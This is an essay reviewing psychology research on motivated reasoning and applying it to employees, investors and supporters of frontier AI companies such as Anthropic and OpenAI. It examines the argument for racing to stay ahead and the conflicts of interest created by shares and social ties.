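An incentive may make someone wish for a particular conclusion, but it doesn't always. An auditor whose firm hopes to keep a client has an incentive to approve the client's accounts, but she might have approved the same accounts without it. People can also have strong wishes when no money is at stake. In a 1954 study, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril asked students from Princeton and Dartmouth to watch a bad-tempered football game between their universities and count the fouls. Each team's supporters saw fewer fouls by their own side than the other side's supporters did.

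People can favour a belief without wanting it to be true. In 1960 Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to find the rule by trying other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students guessed something like "numbers that go up in twos", tried only sets that fitted the guess, and announced a wrong answer. They showed confirmation bias, though presumably none of them cared which rule Wason had chosen.

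It is also reasonable to use what you already believe when you judge new evidence. If a friend says she saw a zebra in the high street, you should doubt her more than if she said she saw a dog, whether or not you want it to be true. An outsider usually can't distinguish this from motivated reasoning, because both make people harder to persuade of some things than of others. Most of the dispute over the experiments is about how to tell the two apart.

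### Unwelcome test results

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told students they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each student put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some believed that a change would mean they were healthy, and others that it would mean they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Students for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited about half a minute longer than the others before deciding that the test had finished. About half of those who got bad news tested themselves again, compared with fewer than one in five of those who got good news.

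Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* summarizes another of their experiments, in which people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information about him. People who liked him kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something good, while people who disliked him stopped after a few.

Both results fit Kunda's account well, since people who disliked the evidence asked for more of it rather than simply denying it. But the saliva test result has another explanation. Suppose that 5% of people have a deficiency and that a test is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the person has it. Of 1,000 people, 45 would correctly get bad news and 95 would get it by mistake, so about two-thirds of the bad results would be wrong. Only 5 of the 860 good results would be wrong. Someone who only wanted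 the right answer would still repeat the test after a bad result but not after a good one. Most of Ditto and Lopez's students presumably felt well and had good reason to expect a healthy result.

### Two studies of the death penalty

The most famous experiment in this field has a similar problem. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the methods between the two studies, so that each method produced evidence for deterrence for some students and evidence against it for others.

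Supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated how well researchers had conducted two studies, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that favoured deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3 respectively. After reading both, supporters said they had become more supportive, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become more opposed, by 1.7, so the mixed evidence seemed to have driven the two sides further apart.

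People could give these lopsided ratings even if they had no wish to reach a particular conclusion. Suppose that half of all studies are careful and get the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest get it right half the time. A reader who is already 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder should think there is a 62% chance that a study is careful if it agrees with her, and a 26% chance if it disagrees. This is because careful studies are more likely to reach the right answer, and she has reason to think she knows what that is. Someone equally sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder should rate the same studies in the opposite way.

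By the same calculation, the unwelcome study should lower the reader's confidence from 90% to 79%, and the welcome one should bring it back to 90%, leaving her no more extreme than before. In this simple case, prior beliefs can explain why the two sides rated the studies differently, but not why their views moved further apart.

It is doubtful, though, that the students' views moved apart. Lord and his colleagues asked them how much they had changed, which people judge badly. A death penalty supporter who has just read two conflicting studies may say "I'm more in favour" because she is in favour. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments to test whether unwelcome evidence strengthens the beliefs it contradicts, and found no sign that it does. They also repeated the 1979 experiment online with 118 people and got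 the same pattern of ratings and self-reported changes. But when they randomly assigned the evidence people read and compared the groups afterwards, people on both sides had moved in the direction of the evidence.

Other researchers got similar results. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, judged that polarisation after mixed evidence was "real but infrequent". Another team tested factual corrections on 52 contentious political issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. The popular idea that facts only entrench people's views is therefore mostly wrong. People do scrutinise unwelcome evidence more harshly, but they usually still learn something from it.

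### The challenge from priors

Psychologists have argued about the evidence for motivated reasoning since the 1970s, when critics said that every supposed case could be explained by what people already believed. Kunda conceded that both sides could explain almost any single study. She hoped to make progress by studying the steps of reasoning as well as the conclusions, and some researchers have since done so. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, and judged them weaker. This shows how people resist an argument, but someone with no preference for either conclusion would also look harder at a surprising claim.

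Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made the objection more precise in 2020. In a typical experiment on politics, researchers randomly assign people to read evidence that is either favorable or unfavorable to their party. If people rate the unfavorable evidence lower, the researchers attribute this to a political motive. But evidence unfavorable to Democrats usually also contradicts what Democrats already believe. Random assignment therefore changes both how much people will like the evidence and how plausible they will find it, and the researchers can't tell which of these affected the result.

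This is a good objection. It shows that many of the studies cited as evidence for the effect of political motives would have produced much the same results if those motives had no effect, though it doesn't show that they have none. A better experiment would randomly give some participants a reason to want a particular conclusion, and would use only people with no prior opinion on the matter.

### Motives assigned at random

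In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues paired students as opposing sides in a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Everyone read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other side had read them too. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed how much a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000 of the actual figure, which was $30,560. If a pair couldn't settle within half an hour, the judge's award applied, and both sides paid legal fees for any delay.

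Half the pairs learned their sides before reading the testimony, and the rest after reading it and making their guesses. When students knew their side first, the motorcyclist's guess was on average about $18,600 higher than the driver's, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle.

The priors objection fails here because the students had no earlier beliefs about the accident, and playing the motorcyclist is no evidence about what a judge thinks. The timing also addresses a simpler worry, that quarrelsome people both exaggerate their case and refuse to settle, because such people should have been about equally common in both groups. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains the idea behind the design, that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate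 they have already made. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same results.

Some evidence also comes from real disputes. Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which each side tended to see the comparisons that favoured it as fair. But Autor points out that the study wasn't an experiment, and that negotiators may have answered strategically. Practising lawyers also tend to be too hopeful about their own cases, but they partly choose which side to work for, so some of them may have taken a case because they already thought it was good. This problem affects any study of people in jobs they chose.

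Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, and chance alone could produce one that large about 4% of the time. The auditors' own estimates of the right figures also leaned towards the company, but not by enough to rule out chance.

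The auditors may have been unusually careful, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. They also had no real client to please, and a real one might well affect them more.

Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments in which members of the public negotiated the sale of a company called E-Settle. They worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and everyone had the same information about the company. Afterwards the agents told the experimenters privately what they thought it was worth, knowing they would earn a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate. The panel's estimate was $14 million. In the first experiment, the sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents said $9.8 million.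 Since exaggerating in private could only cost them money, the agents probably believed their figures.

The agents had some idea that their roles had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had made their estimates about $130,000 too low, but the estimates were about $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the second experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

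Surprisingly, agents whose pay depended on the sale were no more biased than agents who got a fixed fee. Moore and colleagues took this to mean that answering to one side affects private beliefs more than money does. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, too few to rule out a moderate effect of money. The sums were also only a few dollars, so the result may not hold for someone whose shares could pay off her mortgage.

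These experiments still don't show that people's wishes caused the bias. Someone who spends half an hour thinking about a lawsuit from the motorcyclist's side will have the motorcyclist's arguments in mind when guessing what the judge said, whether or not they care about winning. Moore and colleagues discuss this explanation. Which explanation is right may not matter much for judging testimony, because either way people who take a side come to believe a version of the facts that suits it, and paying them to be accurate doesn't eliminate the bias.

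### Numeracy and politics

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people who are good at reasoning are more prone to motivated reasoning. He and his colleagues ran an experiment with 1,111 Americans. Some saw made-up results from a trial of a skin cream. Among the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream apparently did harm, since 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the other patients, but it looks good at first because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

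People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream question. On the handgun question, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan called this motivated numeracy and concluded that they used their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when they disliked the obvious answer.

The finding has not held up well. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported in 2017 that they couldn't replicate it. Kahan and Ellen Peters disputed their result and reported a successful replication. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested the idea on a large random sample of Americans and found no link between skill with numbers and politically motivated reasoning. That was a stronger test than the original, so it seems unlikely that numerate people are generally much more biased than others. But there is also little sign that being clever protects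 people, so a brilliant scientist who is objective about physics may still be prone to wishful thinking about her employer.

Researchers also disagree about whether one political side is more biased than the other. In 2019, Ditto and colleagues combined the results of 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 participants. In each, people judged the same information more or less favourably depending on whether it suited their politics. The average correlation was 0.245, which means that someone judging welcome information would give it a higher rating than someone judging unwelcome information about 64% of the time. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). In *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, Anthony Washburn and Linda Skitka similarly found that liberals and conservatives were about equally inclined to reject science that conflicted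 with their attitudes.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost called the 2019 conclusion by Ditto and colleagues a false equivalence. They argued that many of the experiments didn't properly measure bias, partly because people with different prior beliefs should judge evidence differently. They also argued that other research finds conservatives more dogmatic than liberals. Ditto and colleagues defended their result.

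The first of these criticisms is strong, but it applies equally to claims that conservatives are more biased, if those claims rest on similar experiments. Also, even if two camps are equally biased on average across many topics, they may not be equally biased about a particular one. One camp could be much more biased about abortion, and the other about nuclear power. Still, the evidence doesn't support admirers or critics of AI companies who assume that only the other side reasons this way.

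### Blind spots and remedies

People find such assumptions natural because they notice bias in others much more easily than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) described eight common biases to Stanford students, who on average thought themselves less prone to these biases than other Americans. In a further study, the researchers asked students to rate themselves on good and bad traits, then told them that most people rate themselves too favourably. Among students who had rated themselves better than average, only 24% agreed that their ratings had been too generous, while 63% thought them accurate and 13% thought them too modest.

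Some of the people who rated themselves better than average may have been right, since many people are better than average at something. But they can't have known this by introspection, because a motivated reasoner remembers only the reasons she found, and those seem good to her. A person's assurance that she has allowed for her own bias is therefore very weak evidence that she has.

Telling people to be fair doesn't help much either. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) encouraged participants to treat political arguments even-handedly, but the participants still favoured their own side. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment and asked some students to be as objective as possible, which made no real difference. The researchers asked other students to consider at each step whether they would have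 judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students no longer favoured the study they agreed with.

This technique, known as "consider the opposite", is the best-supported remedy. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried a version of it on 49 pairs of business students, using the motorcycle lawsuit. After reading the case, half the students had to list the weaknesses in their own side's position.

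| | Ordinary instructions | Students listed weaknesses in their own case |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few pairs. The true gap among students who listed weaknesses could easily be zero, or as large as $15,000. The instructions also told students that judges often disappoint people in their position, so some may have lowered their guesses without thinking any harder about the case. But earlier research by Babcock and colleagues found that warning people about the bias had no effect on its own. People who heard the warning expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

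The remedy can also fail if people overdo it. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been bound to happen. They struggled to think of ten, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. Listing two or three good objections probably works better.

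People are also sometimes less biased when they know they will have to justify their judgements. In the studies Kunda reviewed, people who expected to do so relied less on first impressions and stereotypes, but only if they knew before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards was too late, because they had already interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Having to justify a judgement might also increase bias if the audience already wants a particular answer, as the auditors' clients do.

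Most of these remedies require the reasoner to cooperate. An outsider who hears a stranger praise her employer can't make her list its faults, but he can ask her for the best case against the company. If she gives a detailed answer, she has at least considered that case.

### Why a motive doesn't refute a belief

Readers may be tempted to use all this against people they disagree with. C. S. Lewis made fun of that habit in an essay from the 1940s and called it Bulverism, after an invented character named Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Bulver realises that he need never refute anyone again, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and simply explain how he came to be so silly.

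Philosophers call the underlying mistake the genetic fallacy, which is to judge whether a belief is true only by how someone came to hold it. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is very poor evidence about chemistry, but he was right, and chemists could test the idea without considering where it came from. Lewis's own example was a man who thinks he has plenty of money in the bank. You can find out whether this is wishful thinking by adding up the account. His psychology matters only if the sums are wrong, when it may help explain the error.

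Often we have only someone's word, with no calculations to check. A motive can lower the likelihood ratio of her testimony by making her more likely to give it when the claim is false. An accountant who wants to please a client may approve dishonest accounts that she would otherwise have rejected, so her approval is weaker evidence that a set of accounts is honest.

But her approval would never be a reason to trust the accounts less than you did before, however strong her motive was. The Bulverist treats it as one when he says "She would say that, wouldn't she?" and concludes that the accounts are dishonest. He has shown only that he needs other evidence to judge whether they are honest.

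If the accountant gives her reasons, you can check them, and her motive matters much less. It still matters somewhat, because she chose which reasons to mention. Her ten points in favour of the accounts may all be true, and she may sincerely have forgotten three points against them. You can look for the missing points yourself or ask someone who wants the accounts to be wrong, whose list will probably leave out different things.

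## Motivated reasoning among staff and supporters

An employee who explains why she works at a frontier AI company gives outsiders something they can check. Her explanation is often a version of this argument:

- Powerful AI is coming whether or not our company builds it.
- Our company is more careful than its rivals.
- Whichever company leads will shape how things turn out.
- Therefore our company should stay ahead.

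Oliver Habryka gave an unfriendly summary of Anthropic's plan, which the software designer Andy Matuschak copied into his notes in 2023. In Habryka's summary, the company reasoned that "we are the good guys" and that doing a lot of capabilities research would earn it a seat at the table once AI got really dangerous. Habryka didn't think the plan was bound to fail, but he thought it relied heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Matuschak himself complained that the company's statement of its views on safety never discussed the incentives of its founders, funders or staff, all of whom stood to gain from going faster.

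### Checking each step

"Powerful AI is coming anyway" might mean that somebody will build it eventually, or that somebody will build it just as soon if the company doesn't. To defend the company's work, the argument needs something close to the second claim, because a company that brings a dangerous technology forward by two years takes away two years in which people could have learned to control it.

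In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts from a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and concludes that how they build it matters enormously. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants developers to pause as soon as possible while governments try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume only if the talks fail.

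The claim that AI is coming just as soon anyway suits everyone who builds it, because it makes each person's contribution look harmless. An agreement to slow down that held for a year or two would count against the claim, as would evidence that rivals had sped up in response to the company's releases. The Week's *Anthropic: The 'responsible' AI company?* summarises the journalist Charlie Warzel's complaint that the most influential figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all argue that progress is unstoppable. They could be right, since several companies and at least two countries would carry on if one company quit. But leaders who think a halt is impossible won't try hard to arrange one, so the belief may be partly self-fulfilling. Amodei's essay, however, asks for laws that would slow progress, so he doesn't treat the pace as fixed.

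Employees are badly placed to judge whether their company is more careful than its rivals, since most of them have worked at only one of the companies and know the others through the news. If staff at all five frontier AI companies thought their own was the most careful, at least four of the five groups would be wrong. Evidence that a rival tested its models for longer, held more of them back or published more about its failures would count against the belief. Believing that the company is the most careful helps anyone who has to recruit for it, sell to cautious customers or explain the job to a worried relative.

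A company may also be more careful than its competitors without being careful enough. In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, Brangus considers OpenAI and xAI less responsible than Anthropic but thinks the comparison misleads people. Brangus imagines four companies building portals to bring superior beings in from another dimension. Three are reckless and the fourth sometimes lobbies for portal regulation, but Brangus thinks a sensible person would still want to know why any of this was legal.

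The best evidence that a leading company shapes the others comes from Amodei. He says he asks recruits who turned down a rival to tell that company which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* quotes him as writing that, "almost without fail", the other companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but Amodei is not neutral, and the passage doesn't identify the practices or the companies. It also shows only that a company gains influence by attracting good recruits. A company with the second-best model could do that too, unless good recruits insist on working with the best one.

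The belief that leading companies shape the outcome would be weaker if rivals quickly copied the leader's models but not its safeguards, or if they copied safeguards just as readily from a company that was behind. This belief benefits shareholders, as well as researchers who would enjoy working on the most capable models in any case.

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that the company should stay ahead, because racing has a cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if the careful company leads. By racing, it gets an even chance of leading instead of no chance, but the added competition makes everyone hurry and raises the risk by three percentage points whoever wins. (All of these numbers are invented.)

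| Risk of catastrophe if a rival leads unhurried | Overall risk if the careful company stays out | Overall risk if it races |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 12% | 12% | 14% |

In all three rows the company is more careful than its rival, but racing makes the world safer only in the top row, where the rival is twice as dangerous. Someone who has already decided to race therefore has a motive to think that rivals are much worse than their own company.

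### The same argument at other companies

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI's 2018 charter added that the company had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocating for safety and good policy wouldn't be enough.

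Amodei and his co-founders then left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and started Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That summer he said he would pause if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic. So three companies have joined the race partly because their founders didn't trust whoever was already in it, though at most one of the three can have been the most careful.

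The founders' distrust may well have been justified each time. But almost anyone can find a rival to distrust, so the same reasoning would have led them to start a new competitor either way.

The evidence about Google is thinner. When Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left the company in 2023, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He was talking about his life's work rather than Google's strategy, and he didn't claim that Google was the safest company. Neel Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he thinks his own work reduces the risk, which could be true even if Google were neither ahead nor careful.

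OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a more cautious case. Fortune reported in September 2026 that he called it risky to race towards models that build improved versions of themselves, and that he wanted both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might cover every company. Someone can sincerely hold this view and keep racing until the rules are in place. A good test of the view would be whether he supported rules that burdened OpenAI more than its rivals.

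### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in about August 2026, gives the fullest account of how the argument for staying ahead can affect someone who believes it. His account is in a letter to his former colleagues, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. In the three months between leaving and writing the letter, he says he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists who cover the industry.

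Zarkesh believes that Anthropic sincerely started from the premise that the world would be better off if the people developing powerful AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. This premise drew him to the company. But if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and that case can justify compromises on safety. He thinks this helps explain why the company's strategy changed. At first, Anthropic wasn't sure it should work on capabilities at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to think it was desirable to push towards self-improving AI. He also lists safety policies that he thinks Anthropic compromised because of competition, including a commitment to pause under certain conditions.

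He then argues that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He says it also helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (a technique called distillation), and that its "dogmatic and hawkish" view of competitors and of China made cooperation harder.

The letter's central claim is that Anthropic's acceleration and its distrust of rivals support each other. Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so if it came to think better of Altman and OpenAI, it would find its own speed harder to justify. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to stay pessimistic about its rivals. In terms of the table, Anthropic needs to believe it is in the top row.

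He says the same thing happened to him. People who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and he had been proud of his work. He found that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". His biases were harder to spot because his intelligent, well-meaning colleagues shared them. He doubted Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but he didn't fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he left.

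Zarkesh called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he was part of it, according to the Chinese news site ITHome, which relays a Business Insider article. He had been frightened of OpenAI, which seemed to him careless about some risks, and he still thinks Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust it. But he now considers his old view of Altman "far too cynical", as EconoTimes reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). He wants Altman and Amodei to talk more, and his former colleagues to meet people from other companies.

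Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work on regulation and its efforts to warn people about AI. He also credits it with recent sacrifices, such as letting in outside evaluators, delaying the first stage of training for its next model, and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. He doesn't want the company to close. He thinks it is in an extraordinary position to do good, and that its case no longer needs to depend on a low opinion of everyone else.

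The letter cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text, as an example of a rival behaving well. Companies guard these figures closely because the figures reveal how fast their models are improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" that could help the companies agree on how to slow down. He concedes that OpenAI may expect an agreement based on perplexity to favour OpenAI, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. He fears that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to any proposal and won't be able to tell which come from its competitive interests.

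### How much the letter shows

Zarkesh can report first-hand how he changed his mind, and he is a fairly good witness to the mood among the colleagues he worked with. He knows no more than a well-informed outsider about whether Anthropic sped up AI development in China. The policy changes he cites were public, and he describes no meeting in which someone rejected good news about OpenAI because it was inconvenient. Readers don't need to trust him to assess his argument that Anthropic has an incentive to distrust its rivals. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic distrusts them because of that incentive.

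He can't observe his own motivated reasoning directly either. He infers it from how much his views changed after he left, but they might have changed because he learned new things. He met OpenAI's staff, and rivals came to share more of Anthropic's concerns. Someone with no wish to think badly of OpenAI could have distrusted it in 2025 and trusted it more by the end of 2026.

Zarkesh's new views may also be biased. Someone who quit a job partly because he doubted its value would like to hear that he was right, and Zarkesh reports that his conversations since then strengthened his reservations. Many of those conversations were with employees of rival companies, who have reasons to appear trustworthy. He moved from one group of like-minded people to another, though the new group is probably more varied. The letter would be stronger if it described the best case he heard for distrusting OpenAI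 and explained why it no longer persuades him. Part of that case comes from OpenAI's earlier history, including its agreements to silence former staff.

Motivated reasoning can't explain all of the distrust of OpenAI at Anthropic, because Amodei and his co-founders distrusted OpenAI before they had a rival company to justify. That argument doesn't apply to employees who joined later and may have picked up the distrust at work.

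The six-week training delay is evidence against the simplest reading of the letter, that Anthropic always finds a reason to keep going. WPXI reported that Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic's own documents establish when the training would otherwise have started. That is a fair reason for caution, but Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

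### Money, identity and friends

Employees of AI companies often hold a large part of their wealth in their employer's shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion. The Week reports that nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires. OpenAI was also preparing to go public that autumn. An employee who comes to think her company should stop training new models therefore has to consider that stopping could cost her as much as a house.

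It isn't always obvious which conclusion an employee's shares would bias her toward, though. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9%, so an employee with $2 million in shares gained about $317,000. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise. Still, investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster. Shares probably bias employees much more strongly against believing that the company should shut down than against believing that it should test a model for longer.

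Employees who pledge their shares to charity still have a conflict of interest. According to one Anthropic employee, the company matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, with less generous terms for people who joined later. Suppose an early employee with $4 million in shares pledges half of them, and the match also comes in shares. If the share price then falls 10%, she loses $200,000 and her charities lose $800,000. If she cares more about the charities than about herself, the pledge gives her a stronger reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

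Another employee who holds equity wrote that it hardly affected his judgement. He said he doesn't notice his shares influencing him at all when he argues inside the company for something that would cost it money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders needn't believe him. He was more interested in the other pressures he listed, including his social circle, a stable, high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of knowing what is going on.

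In experiments on negotiators, taking a side seemed to matter more than money. This gives his view some support, though nobody has run such an experiment with a million dollars at stake.

Brangus also thinks that friendship may bias employees more than money does. Employees make close friends at Anthropic, and it would be very hard for them to conclude that they and all their friends are mostly making the world worse. In this account, selling out feels like working hard with your friends on something important. Brangus has the impression that Anthropic's staff frown on open and extreme criticism of the company. That impression is second-hand, and Evan Hubinger's public admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is some evidence against it, though Hubinger criticised the state of the science and not his colleagues.

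People who believe their intentions are good can also come to see their company's power as harmless. According to The Week's summary, one former employee told the Washington Post that many staff think they are building AI for the benefit of all humanity and so consider it "responsible" for the firm to gain more power. An oil company's staff would have more trouble reaching that conclusion, because few of them took the job to benefit humanity.

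Identity probably matters less for newer employees. Anthropic had about 1,000 staff in November 2024, according to Sukheja, so at least four in five of the present 5,300 have joined since. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, reported that Amodei was concerned that new hires weren't there for the mission, a much milder worry than the headline suggests. If Amodei is right, the company is gaining employees who have less of an altruistic self-image to protect and may care more about the share price.

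### Supporters outside the companies

People who have never worked for an AI company can also depend on one. Researchers who study how large models work want access to the newest ones, sometimes before release. Brangus writes that many people in AI safety have said privately that they criticise the leading companies less in public to stay on good terms with them. These people know their own motives and have little reason to invent an unflattering one, but their account comes secondhand from one blogger, who names nobody.

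If this is common, a researcher's public silence about a company is very weak evidence that she approves of it. Brangus adds that people also read too much into praise, and soon describe a researcher who welcomes one safety measure as a fan of the company.

A researcher who keeps a criticism of her company to herself may eventually stop believing it. She tells herself that it can wait until after the next round of testing, then looks for reasons why it wasn't very important and finds some. She may not notice when her tact turns into motivated reasoning.

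Investors have used their own version of the argument for staying ahead. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, concedes that critics have a point when they ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders could raise the money elsewhere, and that the world needs his philanthropy most if AI advances quickly. His shares would probably be worth most in that case, so the policy makes sense as insurance. It also means that Tallinn, who funds much of the AI safety field, gains when the companies that people in the field worry about do well.

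Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for decades, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and was concerned that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn, who did invest, was also uneasy about signalling approval, but a world in which he had declined didn't seem obviously better to him. Because Dai avoided the conflict of interest that both men recognized, his views on Anthropic are more useful as evidence, though not necessarily right.

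Career advisers and recruiters have less money at stake but a similar problem. An adviser who has sent thirty young people to work on safety at a company can't easily decide that the company is harmful, because she would then have to ask whether she had harmed them by sending them there.

### The case for the staff

Many employees may have judged their company careful before they joined, and taken the job for that reason. If so, it would be a mistake to attribute their praise to their salaries. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which fits this account. However, a belief formed fairly can still become hard to give up. Zarkesh joined because of what he believed about Anthropic, and he says that he later defended that belief partly because he needed it.

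Employees also know things that outsiders don't. One who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied to a long critique of the company that he had detailed views, based partly on private information, and that he would have quit and spoken out years before if he agreed with the critique. Outsiders can't check that information, so his reply is weak evidence about the disputed facts.

More usefully, he had also written down what would make him quit, both before joining and when new issues arose, and had resolved not to count his pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. His list included a severe or wilful violation of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Writing down such criteria guards against the gradual drift that Diane Vaughan found at NASA, provided that the criteria are clear. When Anthropic later weakened the policy, a reader asked him what would count as a violation if that didn't. The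 same problem affects any criterion that the company can change. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the question of whether staff can "pre-register what kind of evidence would cause you to leave". An outsider could ask this of a friend at any of the five companies.

Joe Carlsmith went further than most in stating his conflicts when he joined Anthropic. He warned that the company might be an echo chamber, and that people absorb the views of those around them. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, and to live so that he could afford to leave or to see his shares lose their value. Anthropic would have to approve anything he wrote about his work there, but he could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself.

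A reader asked Carlsmith why he was taking shares when he would help decide how Anthropic's models should behave. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would largely remove it. But he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to give some of it away, and he also cared about security, freedom and perhaps raising children. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

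This answer is unusually honest, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Disclosure can even do harm. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

Carlsmith's argument for taking the job is also more modest than the one for staying ahead. He says his decision doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is good for the world, because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. He accepts that the only workable excuse for building superintelligence now is that someone else would build it anyway, and notes that people can misuse that excuse, for instance because they want to be part of the action.

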